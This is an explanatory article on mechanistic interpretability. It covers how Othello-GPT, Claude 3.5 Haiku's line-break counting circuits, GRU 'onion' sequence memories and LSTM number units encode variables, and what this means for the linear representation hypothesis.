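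To test whether these neurons affect the predictions, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which makes a move there legal. They zeroed the neurons that respond to one pattern, then compared positions in which only that pattern made the move legal with control positions in which only the other did. The table shows how often the probability of the move fell below a given share of its original value.

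| Probability fell below | All 60 squares: target pattern | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: target pattern | 48 outer squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons evidently help detect the patterns that their trees describe. But even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

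The trees fit well with the labels "mine" and "yours", but this alone does not show that the neurons use a relative encoding. A tree given the colours and whose turn it is could express the same rules, though it would need more splits. The ownership edits are better evidence because they change the activations that these neurons take as input.

### Legal moves before the full board

The network does not always seem to work out the whole board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output step to every layer, to find the first at which its top predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

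The pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. So the delay in getting the full board right doesn't seem to come from a few squares that don't affect the legal moves.

Late in the game, there may be an easier way to predict legal moves, because few squares are empty and each of them is more likely to be a legal move. Combining emptiness with a simple fact, such as whether the current player's discs surround the square, could work fairly well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that edits to a single layer had the most effect earlier in the game, and similarly suggests that the network might rely on surface statistics late in the game.

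The network still uses the board after move 30, however. When Nanda and colleagues edited ownership at several layers in positions after that move, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, about as low as in their main experiment. One explanation is that early layers make a rough prediction from simple features, and later layers refine it using ownership. The rough prediction would then depend on other variables, such as emptiness, and not on a second encoding of ownership.

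### One network trained on several games

In ordinary Othello, a sequence of moves leads to only one board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) removed this restriction by training networks the size of Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of two games. They tested whether each network used one board encoding for both games.

In a variant of Othello called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, a move removes trapped discs, and players can move next to any of their own discs. Chawla and colleagues trained separate "mine", "yours" and "empty" probes for each game and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the probes for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For ordinary Othello and DelFlank,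 it was about 0.67.

Edits based on one game's probe also worked almost as well in the other game. This is good evidence of a shared encoding for NoMidFlip, but weaker evidence for DelFlank. At a similarity of 0.67, an edit along one game's direction moves the activations a long way along the other's, especially when repeated at all eight layers, so the edit could work even if the encodings were partly separate.

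When a sequence of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards, a network with a shared encoding has to allow for both boards. Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip remain hard to tell apart for many moves. For this pair, the MLP in the fourth layer writes a signal that is strong on the squares where the two boards differ and close to zero elsewhere, and a head in the fifth layer passes it on.

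Chawla and colleagues changed the activity of these components before any move had revealed which game was being played. Before the edits, 48% of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. The edits could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. The two possible boards are different variables, since they can have different values on the same input, but they largely share a format.

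DelFlank is different because its games rarely stay consistent with ordinary Othello for more than about 12 moves. On longer sequences that are legal in both, the probe for ordinary Othello was about 99% accurate in the fifth layer, while the DelFlank probe was only about 67% accurate. The network seems to settle on ordinary Othello early and largely stop representing the DelFlank board. Pushing the second layer's activations towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%.

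A final variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares. In a network trained on both versions, the two sets of probes had a similarity of 0.03, about the level expected by chance. A single rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions. The network had arranged the two boards in almost the same way, but along different directions.

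A reader that uses only one version's directions would get almost no information from the other version, so the network needs readers for both. It therefore has two encodings of the same variable, but the tokens determine which one it uses, and it does not need both on the same input.

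## Position in a line of text: characters used and characters left

Many documents, such as emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to determine after each word whether the next one fits on the line. This requires the number of characters already in the line, counted from a fixed starting point, and the number the line can still hold, which depends on where the line ends. These two measures resemble the absolute and relative encodings of an Othello board, but here one network represents both on the same input.

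In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, always between words. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. The text never states the width, and the tokens do not include their lengths, so the model has to work out both.

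### A worked example

In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters per line and the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so eight are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. In a second version of the prompt, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin", which needs only four characters with the space and fits.

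The earlier lines do not determine the exact limit. One of them has 49 characters and would have had 53 with the next word, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. "Aluminum" would just fit if the limit were 51. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the evidence from several lines.

### From token lengths to a count

Each token enters the residual stream as a vector that encodes the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to compute the character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the current token.

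Five attention heads in the first layer compute much of the character count. At the start of a line, each attends only to the last line break. After a certain number of tokens, it spreads its attention over the most recent ones instead. One head makes this switch after about four tokens. A token has about four characters on average, so while the head attends to the break, it outputs an estimate of roughly 4 × 4 = 16 characters. After the switch, it outputs a higher estimate. It also adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Because the heads switch at different points, the sum of their outputs can track the count along the whole line. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

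### The count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. In the space they span, the averages form a twisting curve (a one-dimensional manifold), and position along the curve gives the count.

They also found ten features that respond to different parts of the line. For example, one is active at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone follow almost the same curve, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of one encoding.

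A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction. A linear probe can also read the count from a curve that twists while advancing steadily in one direction, just as height alone gives one's position on a spiral staircase.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the activations in this subspace to zero at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even though they edited only the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three early layers.

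### Conversion by rotation

The model stores the line width at the newline tokens, as the number of characters between one line break and the next. The widths also lie on a curve. To calculate how much space is left, the model has to compare the width stored at an earlier newline token with the character count at the current token.

Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it attends more to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. In a boundary head, the query encodes the count and the key encodes the width.

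A simplified version with a single circle shows how this works. Let u(i) = (cos ωi, sin ωi) represent a count of i, and let u(k) represent a width of k in the same way. Suppose the head rotates the count forward by d characters before comparing the two. The dot product is then

u(i + d) · u(k) = cos(ω(k − i − d)),

which is largest when k − i = d, that is, when exactly d characters are left. With d = 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and a count of 92 matches a width of 100. The same rotation works for every width.

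In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then Gurnee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity rises to almost 1, and the best match for each count is a slightly larger width. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, they found almost no pattern.

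One head is not enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output rises and then falls as the line fills up. Gurnee and colleagues found a head that gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their summed output forms a new curve for the number of characters left, and two directions capture 92% of its variation.

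### Why a curve suits the comparison

Suppose instead that the model stored the count and the width as lengths along single directions. The dot product would then be proportional to i × k. A count of 42 and a width of 50, with 8 characters left, would get the same score as a count of 20 and a width of 105, with 85 characters left, because both products are 2,100. For any given width, the score would change at a constant rate as the count grew, so it could not peak near the end of the line.

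This argument applies only to a comparison inside an attention head. A head could also copy the width to the current token, and a later layer could then subtract the count from it. Single directions would work well for that subtraction.

Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason, which does not depend on the method of comparison. If 150 counts lie along one direction with a fixed gap between neighbours, the vector for the largest count must be very long. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer uses it, which removes most differences in length. After rescaling, the points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, or little more than one degree per count. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts further apart without long vectors.

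The extra dimensions also make the match more precise. On a circle that turns once every 155 characters, the score five characters from its peak is still 0.98 of the maximum. Averaging in two more circles, which turn two and three times as fast, lowers this to 0.91. However, the head needs a linear map that slides the whole curve along itself, which a combination of circles allows but most twisted curves do not. The curve in Haiku is close to such a combination, since circles capture at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of the best possible directions.

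The model may have a curve for reasons other than its usefulness. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found similar curves in simple word embeddings, where each word has one vector, learned from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They proved that if this frequency depends only on the distance between two words on a scale, such as the time between two months or years, the vectors must follow combinations of sine waves. These embeddings have no attention heads to use the curve. It is unclear whether the same explanation applies to a character count, which is not a word in the text.

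### Whether the next word fits

Late in the model, the activations encode both the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits on the line from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

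The AUC shows only that the information is easy to read. Tracing how features affect one another in the "aluminum" prompt gives better evidence that the model combines the next word's length with the space left on the line. The feature with the most influence on the output makes a line break more likely when the next word is too long to fit. Its two largest inputs are a feature that predicts "aluminum" and a feature that responds when the line is nearly full.

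The table lists the encodings that take part.

| Variable | Where the model holds it | What the model computes it from | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | Each token, from the first layer | Token lengths since the last break | Boundary heads, as queries |
| Line width | Newline tokens | Token lengths between breaks | Boundary heads, as keys |
| Characters left | Current token, from about a third of the way through | Count and width | Late features for and against a break |
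| Length of next word | Current token, late in the model | The predicted word | The same late features |

Gurnee and colleagues also edited the characters left directly, at the last token of the "aluminum" prompt, and this too changed the prediction of a line break. The edited value conflicted with the count and the width, which still implied that eight characters were left. The output followed the edited value, so the late features seem to read the characters left and not the count itself. This inference would be weaker if the subspaces for the two quantities overlapped, since the edit would then have changed the count as well.

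### Errors caused by inserted characters

If the counting heads find the start of a line by attending to the last newline, diverting their attention to another token should disrupt the count. Some of these heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, the heads attended partly to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

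They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Without an insertion, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately, and a line break was still the top prediction. A few, mostly pairs that occur in code, such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it much more. These also tended to draw more attention from the counting heads. The errors support the account of how the model counts, but they do not show whether the insertion changed the count, the stored width or both.

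### A new format or a new variable

When line widths vary, the number of characters used and the number left are different variables. After 42 characters, 8 are left in a line of width 50 but 58 in a line of width 100, and the number left doesn't determine the number used either. If every line had the same width, each number would determine the other, and the two would be formats of one variable.

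Ownership in Othello likewise depends on both colour and turn. But researchers have not found a separate encoding of colour in Othello-GPT, whereas Haiku represents the count and the characters left at the same time, computes the characters left from the count, and uses different components to read each. So it is more accurate to say that Haiku computes a new variable than that it reformats the count.

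Some of the features that encode the character count also carry information about the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond to counts of about 20 to 45. One is active at all widths, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line.

### Replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of open models on 1,000 documents with a line width of 150. The table shows how often the models predicted a line break where one was due, and how well a linear probe recovered the count at the best layer.

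| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have a smooth curve like Haiku's, though it needs fewer dimensions and is clearest in later layers. Encoding the count well is not enough to predict line breaks. The probe did slightly better on the smaller Pythia model than on the larger one, but the larger model predicted far more of the breaks. The smaller model may lack the later steps, such as comparing the count with the line width.

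Because every line had the same 150-character limit, the number of characters left always equalled 150 minus the number used. A linear probe that recovers one recovers the other equally well, so these results cannot show which of them the models encode. The curve in the best models turns once about every 155 characters, which may reflect the range of counts in the data rather than a fixed property of the models.

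In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added causal evidence from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main directions of the curve at layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. They also trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, with no feedback on its predictions. This reduced the average error in the position of the break from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

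The improved curve did not account for most of this gain. When Todd and colleagues copied it into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers recovered much more of the gain. Training on the count may also have improved variables that the model computes from it, such as the number of characters left. In a parallel experiment on adding months, training the model to encode the two inputs more cleanly also made its encoding of their sum cleaner, in directions that the training did not target.

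*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) provides the best evidence that other models convert positions by the same kind of comparison. The paper studies Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on tasks such as writing a sentence of ten words. Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the current position with a target length, and their combined output grows as the target approaches. The positions and the target lengths lie on similar curves. In two of the heads, each position matches the equal target length best, while the third is offset, so that early positions match longer targets.

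Dunefsky and colleagues also gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The model predicted that the third would be as long as the others, and it stored that length at the marks that close each string, much as Haiku stores the width at newlines. In strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the activations at these marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The edit changed the target length but not the current position, which supports the view that the model stores the two separately and compares them.

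It is less clear how such curves develop during training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a single line width. The curve for the count appeared fairly suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape, which supports the claim that the model uses the curve. But with only one width, the network could learn when to break a line from the count alone, without comparing it with a stored width, so the experiment does not show how the conversion by rotation develops.

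## Storing a sequence by magnitude in recurrent networks

A standard recurrent network that has to repeat a list must use its hidden state to store every item and its position in the list. The network could give each position its own directions, or it could use the same directions for every position and mark the order by magnitude, with the first item largest and each later item smaller. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found both formats in networks trained on the same task.

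### The gated recurrent unit

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which gates control how much of the hidden state each new input replaces. At step t, a GRU computes a candidate state u(t) and mixes it with the previous state:

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ u(t).

The symbol ⊙ means that the network multiplies two vectors number by number. The update gate z(t) has a value between 0 and 1 for each number, or channel, in the state. Where the gate is 1, the candidate replaces the old value, and where it is 0, the old value stays. The other quantities are

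z(t) = σ(W₁x(t) + U₁h(t−1) + b₁),
r(t) = σ(W₂x(t) + U₂h(t−1) + b₂),
u(t) = tanh(W₃x(t) + U₃(r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + b₃).

Here x(t) is the vector for the current token, and the W, U and b terms are weights. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh to one between −1 and 1. The second gate, r(t), controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

### The repeat task and three hypotheses

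Each input in the repeat task consists of one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker. The network must then output the tokens in the same order, receiving each output as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million sequences. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 numbers repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated practically all of them.

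The researchers edited the hidden state at the end of the input to replace tokens, then checked whether the network output exactly the intended sequence.

Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested it with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions belong to each position. Their second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its last output as input could find the pair that starts with that token and output the second token. If a token occurs twice, the network needs another way to choose between the pairs.

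The third hypothesis came from looking at the update gates. In a network of size 1,024, different channels closed sharply at different positions, each freezing its value at that point. In a network of size 64, all the channels closed gradually and together, so each token would enter the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, a sum of token vectors at decreasing scales, in which the scale marks each token's place in the sequence.

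The table shows the share of edits that produced the intended sequence, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Only the onion edit works in networks of the two smallest sizes. The pair test is easier to pass than the position test because changing one token means swapping both pairs that contain it, so any network that passes the position test should also pass the pair test.

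### Peeling an onion

Gradually closing gates can produce the decreasing scales. Suppose the update gate is 0.9 for the first token, 0.09 for the second and 0.009 for the third. Each later step also shrinks what is already in the state, so the first token ends with a weight of 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.991 = 0.81. The second ends with 0.09 × 0.991 = 0.089, and the third with 0.009. (This ignores whatever the candidate state carries over from earlier tokens.)

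For a simpler example, take scales of exactly 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and two possible tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A gives the state

1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The network reads the sequence back as follows:

1. The largest component is A's, so the network outputs A. It receives A as its next input and subtracts 1·A, which leaves (0.01, 0.1).
2. B's component is now the largest, so the network outputs B and subtracts 0.1·B, which leaves (0.01, 0).
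3. Only A remains, so the network outputs A.

The network also has to keep track of the current scale, so that it subtracts the right amount each time.

The scales can fall more slowly than this. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before. All the later scales together add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67, so they cannot outweigh the current token at scale 1. The same holds for any ratio below one half. All five versions they trained solved the task perfectly.

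A linear probe can find the first token in the two-token example, but not the second or third. The two numbers in the state always add up to 1.11, so all eight possible sequences lie on one line. In order of the first number, from 0 to 1.11, they are BBB, BBA, BAB, BAA, ABB, ABA, AAB and AAA. The first token changes only once along the line, so a single boundary separates its two values. The second token runs B, B, A, A, B, B, A, A, and the best boundary gets six of the eight right. The third token alternates, and the best boundary gets five right.

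An onion saves space because each token uses the same direction at every position. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination would require 270 directions, but the small networks have only 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion needs only 30 directions, each used at nine scales.

### Changing one layer of the onion

To replace the token at position j, the onion edit adds the difference between the new and old token vectors, at the scale for that position:

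h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), where s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b.

The edit uses one learned vector E for each token and one learned value per channel for each of g, γ, β and b. In the two-token example, changing the second token from B to A adds 0.1·(A − B) = (0.1, −0.1). The state becomes (1.11, 0), which is the state for A, A, A.

As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which makes the scale grow by one at each position instead of shrinking. Only 21% of the edits succeeded. This shows that the edit needs suitable scales, but not that the scales have to follow an exponential curve.

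A successful nonlinear edit is not always good evidence about a network's format. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The onion edit is much less flexible, since what it adds depends only on the position and the two tokens. It also fails on some networks that solve the task.

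### How the reader shapes the format

Peeling requires information about which token to subtract, and the fed-back output provides it. Csordás and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters by training other GRUs that received only blank tokens while repeating the sequence. The table compares the two kinds of network at size 64.

| Test | Trained with feedback | Trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
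| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU decoder without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| New GRU decoder with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Peeling probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Edit: subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Edit: subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Edit: onion | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The first two probes must output the whole sequence at once, and they fail on the networks trained with feedback. The peeling probe, which finds one token at a time and subtracts it, recovers nearly everything. The state therefore contains the tokens, but in a format suited to step-by-step decoding.

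Networks of the same size trained without feedback also store the sequence in linear subspaces, though mostly as pairs. At size 128 and above, edits to the subspace for each position almost always succeed. The task and architecture are the same with and without feedback, so this is good evidence that how a network reads its memory affects the format it learns to write in.

The peeling probe works about equally well on both kinds of network, so its success does not show that a network uses an onion. The edits distinguish the formats better. Csordás and colleagues also conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion, which seems too strong. A large enough nonlinear decoder could do the subtractions internally. On networks of size 128, where the onion edit also works well, the new decoder without feedback reached 86%.

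### Two formats in the large networks?

At size 1,024, swapping linear subspaces always works and the onion edit works 94% of the time. The onion edit can probably succeed by reproducing the effect of a subspace edit, so its success doesn't show that the network holds the sequence in two formats.

Suppose one channel holds only the third token because its gate closed just after that token arrived. The right scale for that channel is 1 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. If every channel had a pattern like this, the onion formula would be a subspace edit. The formula cannot produce such sharp changes, but it has a separate curve for each channel, and a thousand gentle curves can approximate them. Csordás and colleagues give much the same explanation, which is that in networks of every size the gates start open and close in order, so smooth curves can approximate their pattern.

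A subspace edit, however, cannot imitate an onion edit, because all the positions in an onion share the same directions. The failure of subspace edits in small networks is therefore evidence about the format, but the success of the onion edit in large networks is not.

The subspace swaps are also evidence against a second encoding that affects the output. A separate copy outside the swapped dimensions would have kept the old token, but the output followed the swap every time. The large networks thus seem to have one encoding that two kinds of edit can change.

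The middle sizes are harder to classify. At size 128, the pair edit works 54% of the time and a linear probe recovers 31% of the sequences. The five networks gave similar results, so it is unlikely that some learned linear subspaces and others learned onions. Each may have used a mixture of the two formats or something in between.

### Rotation as well as decay

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, found a format of this intermediate kind. They studied an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, that had learned to repeat 30,000 English words one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. They measured how much the network's state changed when each phoneme arrived.

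As in an onion representation, the change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank along the word. In networks with random weights it stayed about the same size, so the decay comes from training. But the same phoneme produced changes in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in almost perpendicular directions at distant ones.

Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral", in which the scaling vector shrinks and rotates as the position increases. They compared edits that replaced one phoneme.

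| Edit | Result is a made-up word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The rotation seems to matter mainly at late positions, where the sizes are too similar to tell the positions apart. Adding it to a scale that only decays raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. The onion formula has a different curve for each channel, so the direction already drifts from one position to the next.

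A simpler edit in the same study is closer to a pure onion. It multiplies each phoneme's fixed vector by one number for each position, so the vector's direction cannot change. It scored 0.635, compared with 0.780 for the best edit whose scaling did not have to follow a formula. Scaling magnitude alone therefore achieves most of what such edits can do in this network, and the spiral edit closes more than half of the remaining gap.

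Some of the remaining failures may occur because the decoder has trouble producing sequences unlike those it was trained on, and may have little to do with the format. The onion and spiral edits each succeeded more than 99% of the time when the original and edited words were both real. The spiral edit also did much better on made-up words (0.866 instead of 0.722) when every three-phoneme sequence in them occurred in some English word.

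If the direction turned far enough between successive positions, each position would have its own directions, as in the subspace format. The onion and subspace formats may therefore be two ends of a range. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle between successive positions grows with network size, since they studied only one network.

### Are onions a counterexample to linear representations?

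According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which applies to all features, from a weak version, which applies to some. Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong version.

Whether it is one depends on what "linear" means. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes two meanings. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature.

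An onion representation satisfies the first claim. The feature "token i is at position j" is 1 or 0, and its fixed vector is the token's vector at the scale for that position, so the state is the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. But it fails the second claim, because the vectors for one token at two positions are parallel, and a probe cannot respond to one and ignore the other. With scales of 1 and 0.1, a probe that gives A in first place a score of 1 must give A in second place a score of 0.1.

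The same paper proves that linear decoding requires more dimensions than nonlinear decoding. If at most k of m features are present at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k log(m/k) with nonlinear decoding and roughly as k² log m with linear decoding. This fits the finding that only the small GRUs use onions, although the theorem gives only growth rates, not the size at which the format should change.

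Onion representations do not meet the stricter definition of a linear representation that Chris Olah proposed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Under that definition, features combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. In an onion representation, making a token's vector ten times smaller can move the token to a later position. Olah wrote that if representations were not linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for much of interpretability.

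*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts the onion among the counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. The survey points out that no counterexample can refute the weak version, which claims only that some features are represented linearly. It proposes replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one feature, at one place in one model, on specified data. The GRU results fit this proposal well, since the final state encodes the tokens linearly at size 1,024 but not at size 64.

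The formats also differ by more than a choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about a representation should state which changes of coordinates leave it the same. Stretching the axes of the activation space changes the lengths of vectors, so "the first token is ten times longer than the second" may stop being true when the tokens differ. But any invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel and preserves the ratio of their lengths. Such a map therefore cannot turn an onion, where one token's vectors at different positions are parallel, into a set of separate subspaces.

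### Larger models and other tasks

A network can read a sequence from an onion representation only in order. To read the fifth token, it must first remove the four stored at larger magnitudes. This suits the repeat task, but most tasks need items out of order or need only a few of them. Csordás and colleagues accept that an onion representation cannot serve as a general memory, and that it is unclear whether models trained on realistic tasks would use one.

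They suspect that onions could also appear in transformers, which have to fit very many features into a limited residual stream. An onion's layers would survive the rescaling before each transformer layer, because rescaling a whole vector does not change the relative sizes of its parts, although *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this rescaling may favour directions over magnitudes. A stronger reason for doubt is that a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector.

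State-space models such as Mamba are a more natural place to look for onions, because they too carry a sequence forward in a state of fixed size. Nobody seems to have published a direct test. *LaTIM* (2025) trained small Mamba models to repeat strings of 50 tokens, but it traced which earlier token each copy came from, not how the state stored that token. A single onion would be a poor format for strings this long, because at the toy model's ratio of 0.4, the last token would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ times the size of the first, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to preserve in the sum.

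Standard tools could easily miss an onion representation in a larger model, because many of them look for features that a linear probe can read. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a method that might detect one. It finds the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts it and repeats the search on what is left, much as a GRU decodes an onion representation. On image models and image-text models, the method found features that a single linear step misses, but these reflected concept hierarchies, not sequence order.

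## Recurrent networks that hold two encodings at once

The GRUs in the previous section each seem to store a sequence in a single encoding, either as an onion representation or in separate subspaces. Two other recurrent networks use one set of units for short-range information and another for long-range information. One is a language model that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the other is an agent that plans moves in the puzzle game Sokoban.

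In English, present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "The boy greets" and "The boys greet". Other nouns can come between the subject and the verb, as in "The boy near the cars greets the guy". A recurrent network has to store the fact that "boy" is singular while it reads "cars".

### The memory cell of an LSTM

The language model is an LSTM, short for long short-term memory. Besides its hidden state h(t), an LSTM has a memory cell C(t), which it updates at each word:

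C(t) = f(t) ⊙ C(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ C̃(t),
h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(C(t)).

The forget gate f controls how much of the cell's old value stays, and the input gate i controls how much of a new candidate value C̃ enters. The output gate o controls how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network.

An LSTM uses separate gates to control what it keeps and what it takes in, whereas a GRU uses one gate for both. An LSTM unit with a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0 keeps its value unchanged, no matter how many words the network reads.

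### Two units for long distances

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They counted how often it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero, one at a time.

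Two units stood out, one that matters only when the subject is singular and one that matters only when it is plural. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Sentence | Whole network | Singular unit at zero | Plural unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | Loss under 10 | Loss under 10 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | Loss under 10 | Loss under 10 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | Loss under 10 |
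| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | Loss under 10 | 78.3 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | Loss under 10 | 48.0 |

These were the only two units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on sentences where the two nouns differ in number. But removing either one hardly affects accuracy when the verb directly follows the subject, so the network must also encode number elsewhere.

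To find this other encoding, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the units except these two to decode the subject's number at the subject itself. They then tested the probe at later words in sentences whose two nouns differ in number. It worked well for a few words, but its AUC fell to about zero at the second noun. This means that the probe's predictions were reliably reversed, whereas an AUC of 0.5 would mean that the information was gone. The units therefore now encode the second noun's number in the format they used for the first.

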